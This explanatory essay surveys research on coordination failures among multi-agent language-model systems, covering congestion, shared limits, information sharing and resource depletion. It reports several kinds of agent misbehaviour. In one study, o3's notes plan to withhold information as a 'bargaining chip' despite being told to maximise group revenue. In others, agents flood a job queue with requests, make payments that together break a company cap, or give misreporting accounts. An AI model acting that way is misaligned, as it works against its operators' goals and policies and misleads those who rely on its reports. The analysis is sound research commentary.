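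The models relied on cues such as the order of the options or which one was in the middle, and they did badly where the obvious answer depended on culture. More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option in the list, even though the researchers had shuffled it. Asking for the option most salient to humans changed little, but asking for the most culturally relevant one raised the models' performance to human level or above.

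A focal point helps two agents coordinate only if both recognise it as one. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents with partners they have no prior agreement with. In one game, a Gemini agent recognised that any convention would be arbitrary, chose one anyway to avoid a five-point penalty, and then called it "natural". A partner with a different idea of what is natural would misread that convention.

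### Groups that adjust without talking

Agents that get feedback can correct a bad first guess, but each agent's correction also has to fit with the others'. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares LLMs with people in a game for 2 to 17 players. Each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games also by how much. They cannot talk to each other, and they have 15 rounds.

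Suppose three players' combined total is 25 below the target. If each adds 25, the total is 50 too high. If each then subtracts 50, it is 100 too low. The group would succeed at once if each player made a third of the correction, or if one player made all of it and the others changed nothing. The players have to settle on one of these conventions without communicating.

With numerical feedback, human groups corrected about 77% of the error on average and model groups about 139%, so the models tended to overshoot. In groups of 10 or more, 19% of people kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No model agent did this. Human groups improved from game to game, while most model groups did not.

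The models performed better than their manner of play suggests. With numerical feedback, people in groups of two or three needed 4.3 rounds and the best model needed 5.0. When the feedback gave only the direction, DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning needed fewer rounds than people, both in groups of two or three (6.7 against 9.3) and in groups of four to seven (7.6 against 10.8). The models are also old. The comparison covered two versions of DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3.

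Mixing different models in one group did not help. Maini and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to keep its number more often. Groups did best with an intermediate amount of this training, probably because a group cannot correct an error if no agent changes its number.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Software projects make coordination harder because each agent's code has to work with everyone else's. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. All the agents in a group ran on the same Claude model. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum and a code repository. An agent contributed by opening a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect once someone merges it into the main version. Two pull requests conflict when they change the same part of a file in incompatible ways.

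Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, often made conflicting changes, and then abandoned the conflicting pull requests. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but closed few of them. The share of pull requests that were merged fell steeply as the groups grew, perhaps because the number of pairs of agents that can conflict grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents make 45 pairs, and 80 make 3,160.

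Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of the pull requests they opened, but they did so by hardly working together. Anthropic measured code sharing as the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. For example, an agent that wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another would score 0.18. The median agent on these two models wrote a very high share of the code in its files. An agent that works alone in a file can't conflict with other agents there, but it gets no help with that file, and the file still has to work with the ones other agents write.

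Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing, and even its sharing was low in absolute terms. Anthropic got surprisingly similar results from a plain prompt, a prompt that prescribed roles, and one that put a single agent in charge as chief executive.

The games were bad under every model and prompt. They did not run at human speed, and players could not understand the interfaces. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste, which better coordination would not fix. The experiment shows that Sonnet 5 shared work with fewer collisions, but gives no evidence that sharing the work produced a better game.

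Agents can also fail to coordinate because they are too alike. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) with the same name. The next section covers such correlated choices.

### Information scattered across a group

In a hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option, and facts known only to individual members reveal the right one. Psychologists devised the task to study human committees. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City and East Town have supplies or shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one thing the others don't:

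- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill. No agent can work this out alone, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

Anthropic ran a version with groups of four agents, two options and 400 episodes per model. The agents discussed cases such as hiring or buying property and then voted. Groups running on Mythos 5 gave the right option a majority in about 85% of episodes. Groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%. Four agents voting at random would give the right option the three votes it needs 31% of the time, so several of these groups did no better than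 chance. Anthropic says performance rises with model intelligence, but the figures look more like one large jump than a steady increase.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap with 15 older models on 65 tasks, where accuracy was 30.1% for groups and 80.7% for single agents with full information. They then tested whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, and found that the agents could use the facts once they were shared. On 18 tasks, groups running on GPT-4.1 chose correctly 3.7% of the time. When the researchers attached everything each agent knew to its first message, accuracy rose to 92.6%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 17.3% to 98.2%.

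Simply telling agents to share everything worked less well. In a separate test on three tasks, this instruction raised GPT-4.1 groups to 46.7%, well below the 73.3% that single agents reached with full information. A short procedure with two rounds did better. In each round, every agent stated one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each agent summarised the evidence and voted. The procedure raised GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 80.0% on the 18 tasks without revealing that anyone held private information.

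Discussion helped less in larger groups, improving accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents and by less than 1 point with seven. However, each group size had its own tasks, and the seven-agent groups had only five, so the tasks may account for part of the difference.

People find these problems hard too. Li and colleagues gave three tasks to both human groups and GPT-4.1 groups. After discussion, the human groups chose correctly 38.5% of the time and the GPT-4.1 groups 23.3%.

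### A limit that no agent checks as a whole

Agents can each obey their own limits and together break a shared one. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company where five service agents deal in turn with the same customer. Each may pay up to $20 in compensation without approval, once per customer. Company policy caps the total at $40 per customer per quarter, but no software enforces the cap.

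In one run, three agents paid $15, $20 and $5, which used up the $40 cap. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10. The next agent read the new total of $50 and paid $15, bringing it to $65. Every payment was within the $20 limit for a single payment.

In 47 of 60 runs across ten models, several agents made payments that were each permitted but together exceeded the cap. The frequency ranged from two of six runs for GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol to all six runs for five other models. It happened in 26 of 30 runs under strong performance pressure and 21 of 30 under mild pressure.

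The researchers designed the setting to make this failure likely. The cap was in a handbook that agents had to search for, and the simulated customer asked for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. Checking the payment history took six simulated minutes, while agents had only six to ten minutes to finish a case on time. A large enough payment also raised the customer's satisfaction score, which was the performance target for two of the five roles. Agents in those roles benefited from paying while the company bore the cost, so the failure was partly a conflict of incentives, not just miscoordination.

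*Global Coherence* (2026) describes two agents that share a budget of 10 but cannot see each other's spending. Each sees that nothing has been spent and spends 6, which is valid given what it can see, but together they spend 12. More careful checking by either agent would not help. In Ma and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the agent that broke the cap could already see the earlier total in about two thirds of cases. That agent usually did not know the cap, since it had searched the policy in only 6 of the 48 runs that went over $40.

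One remedy is a shared ledger that checks the total before it accepts each payment. Another is to divide the limit in advance, but that wastes whatever an agent doesn't use. Dividing a $40 limit into five equal shares would also leave only $8 in each, less than the $10 to $15 needed to raise a customer's satisfaction in the simulation. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) reports that running the parts of a workflow one after another broke a shared limit on 51% of requests, and that splitting the limit beforehand did not solve the problem.

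Ma and colleagues tested repairs for the compensation case and four other failures. One AI agent studied the record of a run and located the fault, a second changed the workflow's controls, and a third reviewed the change. The researchers then ran the repaired workflow 20 times.

| Failure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted payments together broke the cap | 47 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
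| A reviewer publicly repeated a powerful manager's false account of an outage | 24 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
| The final email misreported the approval status of a discount | 38 of 150 | 3 of 20 |
| A specialist's restricted data reached someone without permission to see it | 70 of 90 | 0 of 20 |
| A contract went to a reviewer who lacked access to the relevant policy | 149 of 240 | 0 of 20 |

The drop is large, but the two columns aren't fully comparable because the first covers ten models and each retest used only one. A new audit of the repaired compensation workflow also reported other problems in 9 of its 20 runs.

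### Help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tests whether agents help each other when they have no reason not to. Ten copies of one model each hold different pieces of information and need pieces from the others to finish tasks. A public directory lists which agent holds each piece. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps its own copy. Every agent is instructed to maximise the group's total revenue.

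An agent's own revenue comes only from the tasks it submits, so sending information does not affect it. If agents cared only about their own revenue, they would gain nothing by either sharing or withholding, and universal withholding would be an equilibrium. But under the goal they received, sharing on request is the better choice.

Agents could score low because they were unable to do the job, for instance if they forgot to ask for a piece, or because they were unwilling to help. To separate the two causes, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software sent all the requests, the agents still had to decide whether to answer them, so a low score pointed to unwillingness. A low score pointed to inability when software answered every request. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the roughly 204 that a perfect strategy completed in 20 rounds.

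| Model | Agents do everything | Software requests | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but was bad at making them. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when software answered other agents' requests on its behalf, but very badly when it had to answer them itself. Its written reasoning supports the view that it was unwilling to share information. About 39% of its private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The researchers found no such plans in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or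 Claude Sonnet 4.

The diagnosis is less convincing for o3-mini. When its agents did everything themselves, they answered 95% of requests, and the group completed half the possible tasks. That share fell to 17% when software made the requests, although this should have made the job easier. The software asked every holder for every missing piece each round, so the agents may have struggled with the volume. GPT-5-mini's score also fell, though its agents had answered only 45% of requests before the automation.

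The researchers tried three remedies. A bonus for each piece sent, worth 10% of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if o3 had been unwilling to help. Spelling out the best procedure (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once) nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's output. These instructions helped GPT-5-mini more than the bonus did, which fits poorly with the researchers' classification of it as unwilling. Hiding other agents' revenues, public messages and each agent's own earlier notes helped several weaker models but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

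More capable models did not reliably cooperate better. For example, o3 cooperated less well than the weaker o3-mini. But the correlation was measured across only eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, and eight is too few to establish that capability and cooperation are unrelated.

### Would one better-informed agent have avoided the failure?

A group's failure on a hidden-profile task can still be a coordination failure, even though a single agent with all the facts nearly always solves the task. Almost any coordination failure disappears if one agent knows enough. In the matching game, for example, an assistant that knew the other's choice would always match it.

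A failure is one of coordination if the knowledge needed to avoid it was somewhere in the group and the agents had a way to pass it on. The hidden-profile groups meet this condition, since GPT-4.1 went from 3.7% to 92.6% without learning any facts from outside. If nobody in the group had the knowledge, a single agent in the same position would have failed too. If the agent that erred already had the knowledge it needed, the failure is an individual error.

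The compensation case is both an individual mistake and an interaction failure. The billing agent made a mistake because it knew the total and could have looked up the cap. Ma and colleagues count the run as an interaction failure because no single payment could have broken the cap. The first description suggests having the billing agent read the policy, while the second suggests checking the total before any payment goes out. The check is safer because it does not depend on every agent remembering to look up the cap.

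Using a single agent may be the simplest remedy when that agent can hold all the facts. This was already a theme of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Mert Cemri and colleagues. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), the study found that teams often gained very little over a single agent on more than 200 tasks. Roughly 42% of the failures came from how developers had specified and designed the system, and 37% from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or lost context. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

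However, merging the agents is not always possible. A company may have good reason to keep personnel records from its finance assistant, and assistants that work for different people cannot simply pool what they know.

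## Overloading a resource with limited capacity

Congestion is the loss that results when more agents use a resource at once than its capacity allows. Unlike depletion, which the next section covers, congestion does not reduce later capacity. A server that can answer 100 requests a second can answer another 100 in the next second, however overloaded it has just been. The harm comes from the timing of the requests, so 200 requests cause no trouble if half of them arrive a second later.

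*GitHub，被AI 打穿了* (宇航猿, 2026) describes a failure of this kind at GitHub, a platform where developers store and share code. In February 2026, GitHub's engineers cut the refresh time for a store of user settings from 12 hours to 2. Updates once spread over 12 hours now arrived within 2, and the surge overloaded the database that handled logins. Human engineers made that change, but agents that react to the same signal at the same moment can cause a similar overload.

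### The El Farol problem

The best-known model of congestion is the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe and introduced in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994). Each week, 100 people decide whether to go to the bar, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 of them go. They cannot consult each other, and they know only how many people came in past weeks.

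If everyone believes the same forecast, their response makes it wrong. If all 100 people expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody goes. People in identical positions have to choose differently here, unlike the two assistants in the previous section's file-format game, who did well by making the same choice.

In Arthur's computer simulation of the bar, each agent received its own small random set of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60. At any time, about 60% of the rules in use forecast a quiet evening and 40% a crowded one, although the agents kept switching between the two forecasts.

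This result depends on the agents using different forecasting rules. Arthur leaves readers to consider what would happen if all the agents shared the same rules. In that simulation, agents with the same rules and the same history would always follow the same forecast, so attendance would be 0 or 100 every week. Many copies of one language model reading the same figures come close to this case.

People cope fairly well with such problems. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments in which players decide whether to enter a market with limited capacity, and total entry ends up near that capacity even though individual players remain hard to predict.

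### The price of anarchy

Self-interested agents can cause more congestion than necessary even when they settle into a stable pattern. The price of anarchy measures this inefficiency as the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost any arrangement could achieve.

The classic example, from the economist A. C. Pigou, has two roads between a suburb and a station. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so in equilibrium every driver takes it, and every trip lasts 1 hour. If half the drivers took each road, those on the wide road would still need 1 hour, but the others would need only half an hour. The average would be

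½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ hour,

which is the best possible. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ ¾, or 4/3.

If travel times rise linearly with traffic, the ratio never exceeds 4/3, however large the road network. It can be much higher when delays rise steeply near capacity, as they often do in computer systems. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, everyone would still choose it in equilibrium, but the best possible average would be only 0.28 hours, so the ratio would be about 3.5.

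The price of anarchy assumes that agents reach an equilibrium, but agents that run on the same model may never get there.

### Why similar agents are dangerous

Suppose N agents share a resource, and each requests one unit with probability p in every round. Total demand A then averages Np. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is Np(1 − p) if the agents decide independently. If the choices of any two agents have correlation r, the variance gains an extra term, as Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, derive:

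Var(A) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p).

The extra term grows with the number of pairs of agents, so even weak correlation matters in a large group. With 700 agents, a capacity of 200 and p = 2/7, average demand equals capacity. Demand typically differs from 200 by about 12 units if the agents are independent, but by about 100 with a correlation of only 0.1.

The next table keeps p at 2/7 but uses seven agents and a capacity of 2. "Perfectly correlated" means that either all seven request the resource or none do.

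| | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of demand | 1.43 | 10 |
| Rounds with an overload | 32% | 29% |
| Average excess demand, over all rounds | 0.46 | 1.43 |
| Average excess demand during an overload | 1.4 | 5 |

The correlated agents overload the resource slightly less often than the independent agents, but their average excess demand is three times as high. They also leave more capacity unused, an average of 1.43 of the 2 units per round compared with 0.46 for independent agents. This is because average demand equals capacity, which makes average idle capacity equal to average excess demand.

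Positive correlation can therefore make overloads less frequent but more severe. Mori and Johnson argue that it raises the probability of an overload, which is often true but not here. An operator who only counted overloads would prefer the correlated agents. That preference would be reasonable if one extra request did as much damage as five, but not if each extra request added to the delay.

Correlation can also be negative. For seven agents, the variance falls to zero at r = −1/6, so exactly two agents make a request in every round, as happens when agents take turns.

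Copies of one model find it hard to take turns without help. If they receive identical input and their output involves no randomness, they must all do the same thing. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) illustrates this with a game that rewards two players only if they choose different actions. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents that had to pick different targets completed no episodes when the researchers turned off randomness in the model's output. Naming one agent leader and another follower did not help. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that identical reasoning helps two copies of a model when they need to match but hurts them when they need to differ.

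Agents running on the same model do not always act alike, especially if they have different information. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee that gave language models a task first set for finance professionals. Each player had a private clue and could see what others had chosen. The models followed their own clue 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. However, when Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, they began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable.

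### Swinging between two roads

The clearest evidence that agents can do worse by behaving alike comes from a game with two identical roads. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini choose a road each day for 60 days. Travel time on each road was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on it. With 25 agents on each road, every trip takes 60 minutes and no agent gains by switching. This equilibrium is also the best possible outcome, so self-interest alone need not make the group worse off.

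The agents still averaged 96 minutes when each knew only its own road and travel time on recent days. They would have averaged 60.8 minutes by flipping coins to choose a road. In one run, 29 agents took one road and 21 took the other. All 29 on the slower road then switched, while 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road. On the following days, nearly all the agents moved back and forth between the two roads together.

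The average travel time fell to 71 minutes when a daily message gave all the agents the previous day's travel times, and to 64 minutes when the message only named the less crowded road. When Ezaki and colleagues added a warning that many drivers would see the same tip and might crowd that road, the average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents stayed on the busy road. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a driver on the busy road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. The researchers extended all ten runs to 100 days, and the pattern persisted in each.

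Some models did worse than others. The warning also pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash towards avoiding the suggested road, but it added only 3 to 5 minutes to their average trip. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning, versus about 92 in comparable runs without reasoning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck on one road even without the warning. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the suggestion.

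In groups of 20 people, trips averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning, about as long as if each person had chosen a road by flipping a coin. Some people usually took the suggested road and others usually avoided it, while the agents differed much less from one another.

Load can swing between two computer queues in the same way. Suppose queue A holds 60 jobs and queue B holds 40. Moving 10 jobs would balance them. If the agents responsible for A's jobs all see that B is shorter and switch, B ends up with 100 jobs and A with none. At the next reading, they all switch back. Delayed readings make this worse, because agents keep moving jobs after the queues are level. The swing would stop if each job in A moved with probability 1/6, but the agents would need to know how large the gap was, not just which queue was shorter.

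SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) describes a hypothetical version with only two agents, one moving jobs from A to B and the other moving them back. The article, by a Cisco executive, presents this as an illustration of future failures. The real outages it cites, at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare, arose from interactions among conventional automated systems.

### Does sophistication cause overload?

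Johnson (2026) argues in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that more sophisticated agents cause more overload when a resource is scarce and less when it is plentiful. Seven agents competed for between one and six units over 500 rounds. Their language models, from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, had only 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model read recent demand as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicted the next digit. Separate code converted this prediction into a probability that demand would stay within capacity. It adjusted that probability according to whether the agent tended to follow or oppose its own forecast, then used the result as the chance that the agent made a request.

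Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

1. Independent coin flips, with the probability of a request set to capacity divided by the number of agents
2. Identical models that adapt through trial and error
3. Different models that do not adapt
4. Different models that adapt
5. Different models that adapt and form groups with similar dispositions, which Johnson calls tribes

When capacity was below about half the number of agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. When capacity was above about 60% of the number of agents, levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded the resource. The crossover stayed near one half with 11 and 15 agents. Forming groups helped when capacity was scarce, because the usual split into two groups of three and one lone agent limited how many agents acted together. With a capacity of 2, grouping cut overloads by about 12 percentage points relative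 to level 4.

The comparison favours level 1 because its coin flips have the right probability built in. The agents at the other levels did not have figures for the capacity or the number of competitors. Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to run "identical cheap firmware" in the cars, but that firmware could match level 1 only if it had the ratio of stations to cars.

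Simple arithmetic may also explain much of the crossover. At high capacities, average demand at level 5 stayed at around three or four agents instead of rising to match capacity. Seven fair coins would give much the same result, with an average demand of 3.5 at any capacity. The table compares how often these fair coins and the weighted coins of level 1 would cause an overload.

| Capacity | Weighted coins (level 1) | Fair coins |
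|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Deciding by fair coin flips does worse up to a capacity of 3 and better from 4 onwards, which reproduces the crossover without any language model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that sophistication itself causes overload, but it does show that agents can perform badly when their demand doesn't adjust to capacity.

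Johnson found that when the capacity was 1, agents at level 5 that followed their own forecasts "won" 84% of the time, while the system overloaded 92% of the time. But an agent also scored a win by holding back during an overload. At most one agent could use the resource in a round, and only in the 8% of rounds without an overload, so these agents rarely got the resource, and at least 76 of the 84 percentage points came from holding back. An agent that never made a request would have won about 92% of the time.

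The models are also tiny by current standards, and they only forecast digits. Johnson replies that small devices without an internet connection will run models of this size. Johnson programmed the mechanism that formed the groups, so it remains open whether agents on such devices would form groups on their own.

### Larger commercial models

Mori and Johnson tested commercial models in the same kind of game. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players, saw recent demand, and gave a short reason for each choice. In the main comparison, four agents shared a capacity of 2. The larger models, which included GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 53.8%. Agents that decided by independent coin flips would overload it in 31.25%.

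Coin flips are a demanding standard because the researchers told the agents to maximise their own scores. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit when there was room or held back during an overload, and it lost a point otherwise. Requesting a unit therefore earns a point if at most one of the other three agents does the same, and holding back earns one only if all three request a unit. If every agent requests a unit with a probability of about 0.65, both choices are equally likely to earn a point, and no agent can improve its expected score by changing its behaviour. Four such agents would overload the resource in 57% of rounds, even though they choose independently. The smaller models' results were therefore close to what self-interest alone predicts, and only the larger models' result needs another explanation.

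The models' ability may not explain the difference, because Mori and Johnson also varied the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness across the 43 runs. They acknowledge that this may have affected the comparison, and they report no margins of error for it. Their classification of the agents also contradicts the 72.5% overload rate, if both describe the same runs. An overload requires at least three of the four agents, so at that rate the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet they place 19 of 20 agents from large-model runs with four players in a category that averaged only 21%.

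Personality prompts affected the overload rate more than model size did. In groups of three larger models sharing a resource with a capacity of 1, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic agents in 89%. The optimistic agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated by the researchers' measure. They overloaded the resource because each agent requested it too often, which can happen even when agents choose independently.

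### A flooded job queue

Agents in Anthropic's experiments have made the same choice even when they had many options. Eighteen of 30 agents named their code branches "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a writing workshop with no set topic, agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to create something impressive, over half the agents built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another throughout, those with similar projects ran into similar failures. The simultaneous defections in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma experiment fit the same pattern.

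Similar behavior among agents does more damage when capacity is limited. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs through a queue with finite bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

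The agents' incentives probably mattered as much as their similarity. If a free place goes to whoever asks next, an agent that asks 30 times a second is much more likely to get it than one that asks once. Even very different agents would therefore have reason to ask more often, and their extra requests would largely cancel out. Anthropic does not report how many jobs the system could have accepted in that time, so how much useful work the flood of requests displaced is unclear.

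Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for using the queue. It adds that success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations, and on how readily the model cooperates.

Outside the laboratory, the clearest problem so far is growth in total demand. According to 宇航猿, GitHub handled 275 million commits (saved sets of code changes) in a single week of 2026, compared with about 1 billion in all of 2025. The article attributes this growth to AI agents and quotes GitHub's technology chief, Vlad Fedorov, who blamed a series of outages on rapid growth, closely linked services and too little protection against clients that behave abnormally. In August, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reported that a new peak in traffic had caused "capacity failures" and another outage. Neither account gives evidence that agents were making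 correlated choices, and a service can fail simply because it has too many independent users.

### Ways to spread demand

Randomising requests is the easiest remedy. Each agent waits for a random time before it tries, or makes a request with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. The second method needs rough estimates of both numbers. Without them, an agent can double the range of its possible waits after every failed attempt, as many network protocols do. But independent agents still collide by chance. Seven agents that each make a request with probability 2/7 overload a capacity of 2 in 32% of rounds, as in the earlier table. Halving the probability to 1/7 reduces this to 6.5%, but average demand then falls to half the capacity.

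The random choice should also come from ordinary code. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how varied its output is, may change its wording without changing its decision. Mori and Johnson found that reversing 15% of the agents' final choices preserved more randomness than a temperature of 0.7 did. Randomised waiting also relies on agents being willing to wait, since an agent that refuses gets ahead of the others.

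The service can enforce a rate limit itself, so this remedy doesn't depend on agents restraining themselves. A limit of one request per second would have blocked about 97% of the traffic from an agent that sent 30 requests a second. The service must be able to identify each client, because an operator with ten accounts would otherwise get ten allowances. Setting the limit also requires a rough estimate of how many clients will be active, since clients that all obey an overly generous limit can still overload the service together, and a strict one leaves capacity idle when few clients are active. If limits reset for everyone on the hour, agents that have used up their allowance may all return at the same moment.

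Reservations prevent overload entirely. A rota that gives two of seven agents a turn in each round produces the negative correlation described earlier, and demand matches capacity as long as every agent uses its turn. For a job queue, numbered tickets would remove the incentive to keep asking. Someone has to keep a shared record and turn away agents without a reservation. The system works badly if agents reserve more than they need, don't use their reservations, or have urgent jobs outside their reserved times.

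Agents can also set an order without a central scheduler. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* describes a method in which each agent announces a string of random bits, and the strings determine who goes first. An agent could cheat by announcing a string that would put it at the front.

Prices make agents take account of the delay they cause others. In Pigou's example, the right toll for the narrow road is the value of half an hour. When half the drivers use that road, the trip takes half an hour and the toll is worth another half hour. Together these equal the 1 hour the wide road takes, so nobody gains by switching, and the average travel time falls to ¾ hour. To set this toll, the operator has to know how traffic affects delays and how much drivers value their time. The operator must also want to reduce congestion. In *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability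 and Incentive Design* (2026), the bar adjusts its prices to control demand, but it also aims to earn revenue.

A single price may not divide identical agents. If ten agents each value a place at $5, they all want one at $4.99 and none does at $5.01, so a price that follows demand can cause the same swings as a traffic report. Prices spread demand best when users value the resource differently. Operators can add delays instead of charging money. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that suitable increases in delay can bring the worst-case ratio below 4/3. Unlike a toll, an added delay raises no revenue.

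Operators can reduce overloading by deliberately making agents less alike. Ezaki and colleagues gave some agents the warning and others only the travel times. In groups of 20, trips averaged 71 minutes when no agent received the warning, 65 when five did, and 95 when all did. The five warned agents avoided the suggested road just enough to offset the others' tendency to crowd it. To get this mix right, an operator has to know how each set of agents will respond, and the mix may stop working after a model update. Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that combine different models. In Johnson's experiment, different models without adaptation avoided the worst overloads but still did worse than weighted coins when capacity was scarce.

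Operators can also limit what agents see of one another. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) reports that ten copies of a small Qwen model playing an El Farol game tended to do worse as a group when they could see more of one another's past choices. The study tested only one model and one congestion game. Ezaki and colleagues' agents did worst with no traffic report, so hiding information is not a general solution either.

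A more diverse group can do better on average while some of its members still do badly. When Ezaki and colleagues put 15 warned agents and 5 people on the same roads, the group averaged 71 minutes, compared with 96 for agents alone. The people learned to take the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

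## Using up a shared resource that renews itself

A common-pool resource is a shared stock that is hard to keep people from using, and each use leaves less for others. Fisheries, aquifers and grazing land are standard examples. A public good, such as a weather forecast, is also hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else.

Overuse of a stock that renews itself, unlike congestion, can do harm long after demand falls, because a depleted stock usually produces less new growth.

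### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

In a 1968 essay, the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to every herder. Suppose four herders share it, and one more cow earns its owner 10 but causes a loss of 12 in grazing, spread evenly over the four herds. The owner bears only 3 of that loss and gains 7 overall, while the four herders together lose 2. Every herder has the same incentive, so they keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons. Many scholars and officials took it to mean that someone outside the group had to impose a remedy.

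The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that users often change the rules themselves. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources, looking mainly for fisheries and irrigation systems with records good enough to compare. The specific rules varied too much to explain which systems lasted, but the lasting systems shared some broader features. It was clear who could use the resource, and limits on use suited local conditions. Most users had a say in the rules. The people who monitored use were accountable to the users, and sanctions started small and grew for repeat offenders. Users did not rely on the grim trigger of permanent retaliation in any of the cases.

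Ostrom also ran laboratory experiments in which eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the resource, while the Nash equilibrium was 64. Groups that could not communicate put in more than 64. When players could fine each other but not talk, they spent so much on fines that they lost much of the benefit. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the highest possible return.

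Hardin's prediction is therefore most accurate when the users of a resource cannot communicate and know nothing about each other's past behavior. Agents with different owners may often be in that position.

### Why a decline speeds up

The standard model of renewal is logistic growth. If S is the current stock, K the largest stock the environment can hold, and r the growth rate when the stock is very small, then in each round

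growth = rS(1 − S/K).

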